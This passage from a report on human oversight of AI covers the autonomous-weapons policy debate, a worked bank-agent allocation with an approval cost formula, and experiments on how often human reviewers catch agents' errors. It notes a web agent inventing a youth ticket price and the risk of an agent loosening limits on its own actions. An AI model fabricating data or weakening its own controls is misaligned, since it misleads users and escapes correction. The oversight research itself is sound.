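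The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This duty is stronger than the directive's because people would actually have to exercise the judgment that the design makes possible. The draft still doesn't define the appropriate level.

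It is more specific about equipment. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These requirements might be hard to meet for a drone built to fight without a radio link. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, much as the IAEA's 1992 method used operating experience from nuclear plants.

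The draft would reserve one decision entirely for people, which is whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is a mandatory allocation to a person in the sense of the 1983 procedure. The House committee's version was shorter and deferred more to the department. When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the Senate language would become law.

### Anthropic's contract limits

Anthropic, an AI company, had meanwhile tried to set its own allocation through its contract, which barred the department from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The department rejected Anthropic's position on February 27. It also designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers (Nguyen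 and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

The EU Act lets a supplier require human approval in its instructions for use. In the US, NSPM-11 instead places responsibility with commanders and the heads of agencies. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no supplier should be able to disable or restrict a system that forces depend on.

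Both positions have merit, since the supplier probably knows more about how its model fails, while the commander knows the mission and has to answer for the result. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, points out that the dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should draw the line, at least for surveillance, and thinks Congress should. The nuclear procedure doesn't help much here because it requires the panel to look for assignments fixed by law or policy but assumes everyone knows whose law or policy counts.

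### A fixed requirement or a judgment of context

Critics of the directive want a rule that the department can't change on its own. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. After the break with Anthropic, Human Rights Watch argued in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service.

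Part of their case is about responsibility. If the swarm hunts down the scattered tanks and hits a civilian truck, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation is to blame. Requiring a person to select every target would at least ensure that an identifiable person made that decision. Another objection is moral, and better performance wouldn't answer it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

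The US government replies that the law of war already governs these weapons and that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. It made the second point in a later paper for the UN talks (U.S. government, 2019). A weapon that recognizes its target precisely may do less harm than a person firing at a map reference, but this claim needs evidence for each weapon. The government's case is strongest for defense against incoming missiles, because the crew could die waiting if each shot required approval.

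Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group that campaigns for arms control of robots, proposed varying the level of human control with the weapon and its use. They thought a uniform rule would be inadequate because weaker control might be enough for some defensive systems, or for weapons in very limited surroundings, but not for a weapon that picks its own targets in a town. Their proposal accepts the American argument about context without leaving each army to decide privately what the context requires, provided that governments agree in advance on the categories of weapons and uses.

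Governments have been slow to reach that kind of agreement. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a group of government experts has considered proposals for both regulation and political declarations. The talks work by consensus, and as of March 2026 the US government did not support a ban. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that governments had not achieved this, partly because they disagree about how to define the weapons.

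## A worked allocation for an AI agent in a bank

Governments at the UN have to agree on what an autonomous weapon is before they can decide which of its decisions need a person. A company has an easier task with its own software because it can define the functions itself and write down a decision for each one. Suppose a European bank adds an AI agent to its customer chat and connects it to the systems that hold accounts, cards and loans. The bank and all its figures are made up for illustration.

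The bank convenes a panel like the one in the 1983 procedure, with engineers, a human-factors specialist and experienced staff from the branches and the fraud team. A lawyer advises on what the law reserves for people. The panel takes six functions through the steps:

| Function | Step that settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer balance questions | 7: automation is clearly better | Automate |
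| Freeze a card during suspected fraud | 1: people are too slow | Automate, with a residual human role |
| Refund up to €50 | 14: cost and preference | Automate |
| Refuse a loan | 3: the law requires a person | A loan officer decides |
| Change the fraud rules | 3: policy-level control | The fraud manager decides |
| Close an account | 6: split into three | Automate the preparation and execution; an employee makes the decision |

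### How the panel decides

Balance questions are easy to allocate. No law or policy reserves them for a person or a machine, and at step 7 the panel finds that software clearly does better than an employee who would read the same number off a screen. Confirming who is asking has much worse consequences if it fails, so the panel should allocate it as a separate function. Employees still need to be able to help a customer who says the balance is wrong.

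A thief with a stolen card number can make several payments in a minute. By the time an employee has read the case, the money may be gone, so step 1 makes automation mandatory. Step 2 is no obstacle because banks already have software that can freeze a card. The residual human role takes more thought. The sample allocation record that Pulliam and colleagues give has six fields, which the panel might fill in like this:

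| Field | Entry for the card freeze |
|---|---|
| Function | Freeze a card when fraud seems likely |
| Systems involved | Card payments, fraud scoring, customer chat, the fraud team's case list |
| States to plan for | Normal day; wave of fraud; faulty fraud scoring; customer abroad with no other card |
| Control requirements | Stop further payments within seconds; release honest customers quickly |
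| What automation does | Score payments, freeze the card, tell the customer why |
| What people do | Check the case, release the card, suspend automatic freezing |

The list of states is useful because it makes the panel consider what happens when the automation is wrong. If faulty scoring froze ten thousand cards, employees couldn't release them one by one. The fraud team therefore needs a control that suspends all automatic freezing, as well as one that releases a single card, and somebody has to be on duty at night to use them.

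Deciding whether to automate fraud checks involves more than speed. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) compares automation with having people review every transaction. It weighs the review costs saved and the fraud that automation blocks but a reviewer would have missed against the fraud that automation misses but a reviewer would have caught, and the trouble caused to honest customers. The comparison has no term for delay, so it would leave out the main reason for automating the freeze.

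The first thirteen steps don't determine whether the agent or an employee should handle refunds of up to €50, such as for a fee the bank charged twice. Both would handle them acceptably, and a customer can wait a day. At step 14, the bank chooses automation because it is cheaper and customers like getting their money immediately. Another bank could reasonably assign these refunds to its staff.

EU data protection law generally prevents a bank from refusing a loan by machine alone, with some exceptions. The lawyer finds that none applies, so step 3 gives the refusal to a loan officer. In step 4 the panel must check that the officer can do the job. If the bank expects two hundred decisions in a seven-hour day, the officer has about two minutes for each, which isn't enough to read an applicant's file and disagree with the agent. The panel must then send the function back. The bank could have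 the agent organize the files so that each takes less time to judge, or hire more officers.

Bank of Singapore, a private bank, divides the work similarly. Its agents read customers' tax and property documents and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth. Employees validate and approve the memo, and the agents make no credit decisions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes this example.

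The fraud rules determine when the bank freezes a card. The agent might notice that thieves are testing stolen cards with €1 donations to a charity, and draft a rule that freezes a card after two such donations. Adopting the rule is policy-level control because the bank has to decide how many honest donors it will inconvenience to stop one thief. An agent that could change the rules could also loosen the limits on its own actions. The fraud manager therefore decides whether to adopt the rule. Under step 15, the agent supports that decision by running the draft on last month's payments and counting the cards the rule would have frozen.

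Closing an account involves several jobs. Software is good at finding every pending payment and standing order, and at transferring the remaining money. But deciding whether to go ahead can be difficult, because a relative may be putting pressure on the customer or a thief may be using the customer's phone. A mistaken closure can also leave someone's rent unpaid. The panel shouldn't allocate all of this to either the software or a person, so at step 6 it splits the function into preparing the closure, deciding on it and carrying it out.

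On the second pass, the panel automates the preparation and the execution at step 7. The decision goes on to steps 9 and 10, where the panel divides the mental work between the agent, which assembles the evidence and makes a recommendation, and an employee, who decides. This is the closest the 1983 procedure comes to human approval of an AI system's action, but the procedure gives the panel no way to work out whether the employee will prevent enough mistakes to justify the expense and delay.

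### Does approval save more than it costs?

Pulliam and colleagues do have a cost test, but it compares the costs of developing equipment, training a crew and running both over the plant's life. For a decision that an agent makes thousands of times, the bank can also estimate what approval saves each time. On average, approval pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B + w

For closing an account, the bank estimates:

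| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of the agent's decisions that are wrong | 0.02 |
| d | Share of those errors that the reviewer catches | 0.6 |
| L | Loss from an error that goes ahead | €2,000 |
| c | Cost of one review | €4 |
| f | Share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks | 0.05 |
| B | Benefit lost when that happens | €50 |
| w | Cost of delay | €1 |

Without approval, errors cost the bank and its customers an average of €40 per closure (0.02 × €2,000). The reviewer catches 60% of them, which saves €24. The review costs €4, wrongly blocked closures cost €2.45 and the delay costs €1, a total of €7.45. Approval therefore saves a net €16.55 per closure.

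This reviewer makes the bank's decisions less accurate. The agent alone is right 98% of the time, but when the reviewer must approve its decisions, the outcome is right only 94.3% of the time, because the reviewer blocks far more good closures than bad ones. Requiring approval is still worthwhile because letting an error through costs forty times as much as blocking a good closure.

A bank that looked only at accuracy would therefore drop the reviewer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that passing a group of cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the model on those cases. In its environmental case study, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time to break even. Its separate rule for minimizing cost, which weights misses and false alarms differently, is a better guide to account closures.

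The result depends heavily on d, which the bank is likely to know least about. If the reviewer caught fewer than about 19% of errors, approval would cost more than it saved. *READY or Not* (2026), on companies' use of agents, found a similar sensitivity. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 deployment policies could meet their reliability targets only by sending every case to a person.

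If the reviewer stays the same but the agent improves, approval also costs more than it saves once fewer than about 0.6% of the agent's closures are wrong. The bank would have to repeat the calculation whenever it changed the model.

Refunds clearly fail the test. With the same p and d and a loss of €50, approval saves €0.60, which is less than the €4 cost of the review alone. Even a perfect reviewer would save only €1. The gap is wider for agents that make tiny payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studied payments with a median of $0.007 and assumed that each human review cost $1. Its fraud checks cost $138, including $123 for human review, to protect $18 of payments. It concludes that at this scale a person can't review each payment, only the agent making them, once enough evidence has accumulated.

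The bank could treat refunds the same way, by having someone look at a customer's tenth refund or at a sudden rise in the total. A daily limit would also help, because the formula uses an average error rate, and a fault that made the agent refund everyone who asked could cost the bank €50 ten thousand times before anyone noticed.

### What the formula assumes

The formula has a close published relative. For software that reads financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the rule that a person should check a field if

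q < 1 − r − c/L

Here q is the probability that the software read the field correctly, and r is the probability that an error remains after review. If the reviewer never introduces new mistakes, r equals p(1 − d) and the rule reduces to p·d·L > c. This is the bank's formula without wrongly blocked actions and delay, which the paper mentions as complications a fuller model may need.

Because q applies to an individual field, the bank may also not need to treat all closures alike. Suppose the agent could sort them into two equal groups, one with an error rate of 3.8% and the other with 0.2%. Reviewing only the riskier group would cover 95% of the errors at about half the cost, raising the saving from €16.55 to about €19.10 per closure. This works only if the agent's uncertainty reliably predicts its errors.

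Agents also build on their own earlier work, so one error can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In one of its examples, it is best to review about a fifth of actions even though the basic harm, before errors spread, is only a third of the cost of a review. For the bank's refunds, where the basic harm is €1 and a review costs €4, it would be best to review none at the same rate of spread. The model overstates the benefit of review, though, because it assumes that reviewed actions cause no harm.

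Whoever chooses L strongly influences the answer. Much of the €2,000 is the customer's loss, from missed rent and days spent sorting out the problem. If the bank counted only its own loss of, say, €500, approval would save €6 and cost €7.45, so the bank would drop the approval requirement.

The bank could also reduce L by letting customers reopen an account within 30 days. The average loss might then fall to €200. Approval would save only €2.40 per closure, and the bank could let the agent close accounts without it. This resembles the British nuclear preference for engineered protection over reliance on people, and it works without anyone having to stay alert.

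The loan refusal and the fraud rules should not go through this calculation. The panel assigned them to people because of law and policy, and a favorable error rate doesn't override either.

### How published schemes choose approval points

Most published schemes for AI agents start with an action's consequences and whether anyone can undo it. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behavior, and suggests letting users add their own limits. Its advice on high-stakes and irreversible actions would put a person in charge of the loan refusal and the account closure, as the panel did.

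They differ on refunds, because IMDA gives making payments as an example of an irreversible action. Elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. That would resolve the conflict, but IMDA doesn't explain how to choose the amount. It can be calculated with the formula: if the other estimates stay the same, approval would be worth its cost for refunds above about €620.

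*Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people work alongside a web agent, has a stricter rule. The agent needs approval before it submits a form, sends an email or buys something, but not before it types an ordinary search query. This rule would have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but it would also interrupt every refund that the agent made through a web form. The rule is an instruction to a language model, which has to recognize the risky action each time. IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding software where possible, since an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction.

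*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent ask a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. This rule is easy to program and would catch most of what worries the bank. But it doesn't account for how well the person checks, so it would send an account closure for review whether the reviewer catches 60% of errors or none.

A few schemes come closer to assessing whether a person can do the job. Dayos, a company whose agent handles internal IT requests, scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether human oversight was realistic. According to IMDA, the agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.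 Dayos's check on whether oversight is realistic resembles step 4, and keeping permissions away from the agent resembles the panel's decision on the fraud rules.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes verifiability, meaning how easily someone can check the result, among the task characteristics that should guide delegation. Verifiability helps predict d, because a reviewer can quickly confirm that the bank charged a fee twice but may never find out whether a relative is pressuring a customer.

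IMDA also advises companies to monitor how often reviewers override the agent, because a low rate may mean they are approving everything. But the override rate is a poor substitute for d. The bank's reviewer blocks about 6% of closures, and four out of five of those should have gone ahead. A colleague who blocked 6% at random would have the same override rate but catch only 6% of the errors, far below the 19% needed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, which measures d directly.

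The order in which a scheme considers the options also matters. In the approval pattern in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. This is a sensible default for actions nobody anticipated, but as a way to design a job it has the same fault as the Fitts list, because it gives people whatever work is left over.

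Other schemes assign a level of autonomy to the agent as a whole. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, which fits the nuclear view that ability alone doesn't determine an allocation. But no single level would suit the bank's agent, because the bank's staff need to be approvers for account closures and observers for card freezes.

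In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) take an approach closer to function allocation. They want developers to specify what an agent may do, with what authority and oversight, and how control returns to people, instead of burying these choices in prompts and software settings. They also begin by asking whether the job needs an agent or something simpler would do, which isn't one of the 1983 steps. For the balance questions, the bank might find that a button in its app is enough.

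Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues (2026) have built software that allocates tasks between people and AI in software engineering and manufacturing, and adjusts the allocation as circumstances change. Their aims include efficiency and oversight, but also preserving human capability. *The generative paradox* (2026) likewise argues for counting the skills people gain or keep among the results of an allocation. This view is consistent with steps 11 and 12 of the nuclear procedure, which cover cognitive support.

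*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving a proportion of actions for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. This also conflicts with the formula. If the bank gave one refund in fifty to its staff, the formula would count almost all of the cost as waste. But the same staff have to notice when the agent's refunds start going wrong, which is harder if they haven't handled a refund in two years.

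## Experiments on whether a human check improves AI decisions

The imaginary bank assumed that its reviewer would catch 60% of the agent's mistakes. Anyone who relies on a person to catch errors assumes some such rate, usually without writing it down. Researchers have measured this rate in several settings, and in the experiments closest to approving an AI agent's work, people caught about half of the errors or fewer.

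### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did alone and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. This resembles human approval, although the person was usually choosing an answer rather than permitting an action.

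The combinations did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone. The average loss was 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts an average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results, where the 50th would mean no difference. The loss is small, but on performance alone it would have been better to use only the better performer.

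The average hides a large split, which shows up in two tasks that one team of researchers ran in the same way:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people would have scored 73% by always agreeing with the AI, so they must have overruled more right answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Across all the experiments, adding AI improved results when people were better at the task (a gain of 0.46), while adding people made results worse when the AI was better (a loss of 0.54). This is discouraging for human approval, because AI has since become stronger at many tasks.

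Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI. They had AI agents search the literature and extract results from 420 papers, then checked small samples of the agents' work. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, and excluding the outliers among them reduces the loss to 0.20. So newer models haven't removed the loss, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that it has grown. The collection includes only peer-reviewed work, so most of the models were probably weaker than those people use now.

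A trial with doctors shows how little people can gain from access to an AI model that outperforms them. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, researchers gave 50 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The median score was 76% for doctors who could consult a language model and 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

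An experiment from 2022 had more encouraging results, with people who questioned a language model outperforming both the model and people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed its data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues think some of the original benefit came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't require anyone to recognize a bad argument, and it works less well as models become able to answer the questions that people can.

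These results don't settle whether approval is worthwhile, since accuracy scores count every mistake equally. The bank's reviewer lowered accuracy and still saved money.

### A test with recruiters and lenders

The EU AI Act relies on human oversight partly to protect people from discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether oversight does this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

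The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep money they had been lent. They used the results to train models that predicted who would be a good worker or borrower. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality. A "generic" version included them, and favored men and, less strongly, Germans.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, using the generic system, the fair one or no AI. The researchers warned those who had the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid everyone according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

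The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI, they had favored women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The generic system reversed the gender bias, so they discriminated against women.

Even when the machine's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice. The professionals ignored a lot of useful advice, but their decisions still reflected the bias.

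EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarized the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair for this kind of oversight, but the professionals had little reason to resist the bias because they were paid for picking productive workers and reliable borrowers, not for treating applicants equally. This incentive may be realistic, because in follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

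### Checking the work of AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, came closer to measuring the bank's 60%. They asked 36 people who knew Python to build six small features with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. They told participants beforehand that these checks covered only basic functions.

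In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each of the 71 hidden defects for which they had a result:

| What participants did | Defects |
|---|---|
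| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. An approver only has to refuse, so the four defects that participants recognized but couldn't fix should count too, which raises the figure to 45%. That is less than the bank assumed but well above the roughly 19% it needed. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

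*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking Magentic-UI, the web agent that asks before it submits a form. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, who worked at a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. When it couldn't find the youth price, it usually made one up. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, and none got the right answer.

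For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. They compared it with the ordinary record of the agent's steps, using questions that the agent had answered wrongly half the time. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display helped them find errors faster, but it also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. These differences are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but a company that asked its reviewers how they liked the new display could easily conclude that oversight had improved, even if they caught no more wrong answers.

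*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the output, and should supervise the work as it happens. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that seeing the process isn't a simple remedy. In their second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. (The questions differed between displays, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty.)

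### Automation bias and loss of awareness

Pulliam and colleagues argued in 1983 that "man is not a good monitor", mainly because attention drifts. Automation bias can affect even someone who is paying attention.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms one at a time, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

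Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

Older research on automation looked at what happens when it fails and people have to take over. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarize their earlier meta-analysis of 18 such studies. People performed better and had less to do when automation took over more of the work, as long as it functioned. When it failed, they did worse than people who had worked with less automation, and they tended to know less about the state of the system. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

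In that meta-analysis, the harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analyzing the situation to choosing what to do, though very few studies tested this. An agent that proposes an action for approval is already choosing what to do. The experiments also lasted hours or days at most, so they provide little evidence about the skills an employee loses over years of not doing a job.

Most of the participants were students, so the effect may not hold for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator of their control room, using a system that guided them through procedures with varying amounts of automation. The crews' situation awareness improved as automation increased, and they handled failures no worse. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues also found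 results favorable to automation in a realistic control task, where people's performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment hadn't tested their claim, because the equipment failed but the automated guide never did. They added that the awareness measure covered which readings mattered but not what the readings were, that each condition had only eight crews, and that the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. The first objection seems decisive, since a guide that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. Whether the effect occurs in control rooms remains an open question.

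The coding experiment partly supports the 1983 view of people as monitors, but it suggests a different cause for their failures. Most participants did more than the task required, but they failed because they didn't know what to test. Asking for approval at each step can regain a reviewer's attention, but it can't give them that knowledge.

Pulliam and colleagues' remedy was to give operators some of the real work. The 2026 meta-analysis offers modest support for this, since human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. But this is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in its three experiments of this kind. If the result holds up, splitting a function between a person and a machine would be a better use of people than having them check the finished product.

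### What helps people notice errors

In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so requiring everyone to spend ten minutes might achieve much less than the difference suggests. The successful participants also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their on-screen activity could therefore reward the less successful ones.

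Subject knowledge helped more clearly. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that a bank should choose someone who understands account closures to approve them, rather than someone who is good with AI tools. There is less evidence on training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from a language model after training in how to use AI, but this doesn't show that training helps them catch bad advice.

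The evidence on whether explanations from AI help people is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024. In 2026, they found that people improved more with AI that explained itself, but only in comparison with people working alone. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson found that showing control-room operators what the automation was doing helped when the automation controlled individual components. They couldn't repeat the result with automation that carried out procedures, which is more like an AI agent.

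A system can present arguments for two possible answers instead of explaining only one. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, an older model that got 75% of them right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. It could still be useful where missing an error would have serious consequences. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

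A reviewer could also decide before seeing the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues list delaying the answer among remedies other researchers have proposed, but they didn't test it. All participants in their first experiment gave an estimate before talking to the model, so there was no comparison group that skipped this step. The idea is plausible, but the reviewer would have to do the work first, which would remove much of the saving from using an agent.

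Planted errors are a good way to measure how much reviewers catch, but it is less clear that they make reviewers better. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a planted error may make reviewers more attentive only briefly.

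### What the laboratory leaves out

The bank's agent makes mistakes in 2% of closures. In these experiments, 30% to 50% of the later mammogram suggestions and web answers were wrong, and two-thirds of the coding tasks contained a defect. A reviewer who sees one mistake a week will probably be less alert than someone who has just seen three in an hour, so people may catch a smaller share of mistakes in practice than they did in the experiments.

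Low stakes, by contrast, can make participants check less than they would in serious work. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the consequences had been serious. Many participants were also new to the tools or the work. The NRC's own research on control-room tasks began with three experiments on novices, but the NRC then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full simulator. Few studies of AI oversight have had a similar second stage.

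How many errors people catch also depends on the type of error. Participants resolved 75% of the hidden defects in the easiest coding task and 8% in the hardest, a gap the researchers hadn't foreseen when they tried the tasks out. A company therefore can't apply one catch rate from a published study to everything its agent does. It has to measure its own reviewers on each function, using the kinds of mistakes its agent makes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, the time it takes and whether people recover from the error, instead of checking only that an approval step exists.

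Other reasons for involving a person can still hold even if that person catches few errors. *Better Together* (Corrêa, 2025), an article on fairness and the AI Act, identifies accountability as one of them.

But responsibility depends on the ability to check. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that a person who gives final approval isn't meaningfully responsible if they don't understand what they are approving. A loan officer with two minutes for each file could take the blame for a bad refusal they had no real chance to prevent.

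The experiments are even less informative about the claim to a hearing. The recruiters and lenders in the Commission's study saw each applicant as six entries in a table. Some of them said in interviews that they were most useful in judging an applicant's particular situation, but the table contained nothing about that situation, and applicants had no way to describe it to them.

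## Records of human approval in deployed AI systems

People in an experiment know they are being studied and usually have little else to do, whereas people at work approve requests between other tasks, for months. AI agent developers log some of these workplace approvals, and journalists and official investigators have examined similar approvals at an insurer, a tax authority and an army.

### What users of coding agents approve

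Most of the field data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so it may not reflect a change over time.

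By June 2026, almost half of users working from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to supervising.

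That reading is reasonable, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people were catching dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up after ten.

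Anthropic is reporting on its own product here, and Claude did much of the classifying because privacy rules kept staff from reading the conversations. Of the actions agents took through Anthropic's general programming interface, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop. The true share is probably lower, because staff found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

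*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from Stanford, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. But Claude stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked more often than people interrupted. The developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions, so neither dataset shows what a typical user does.

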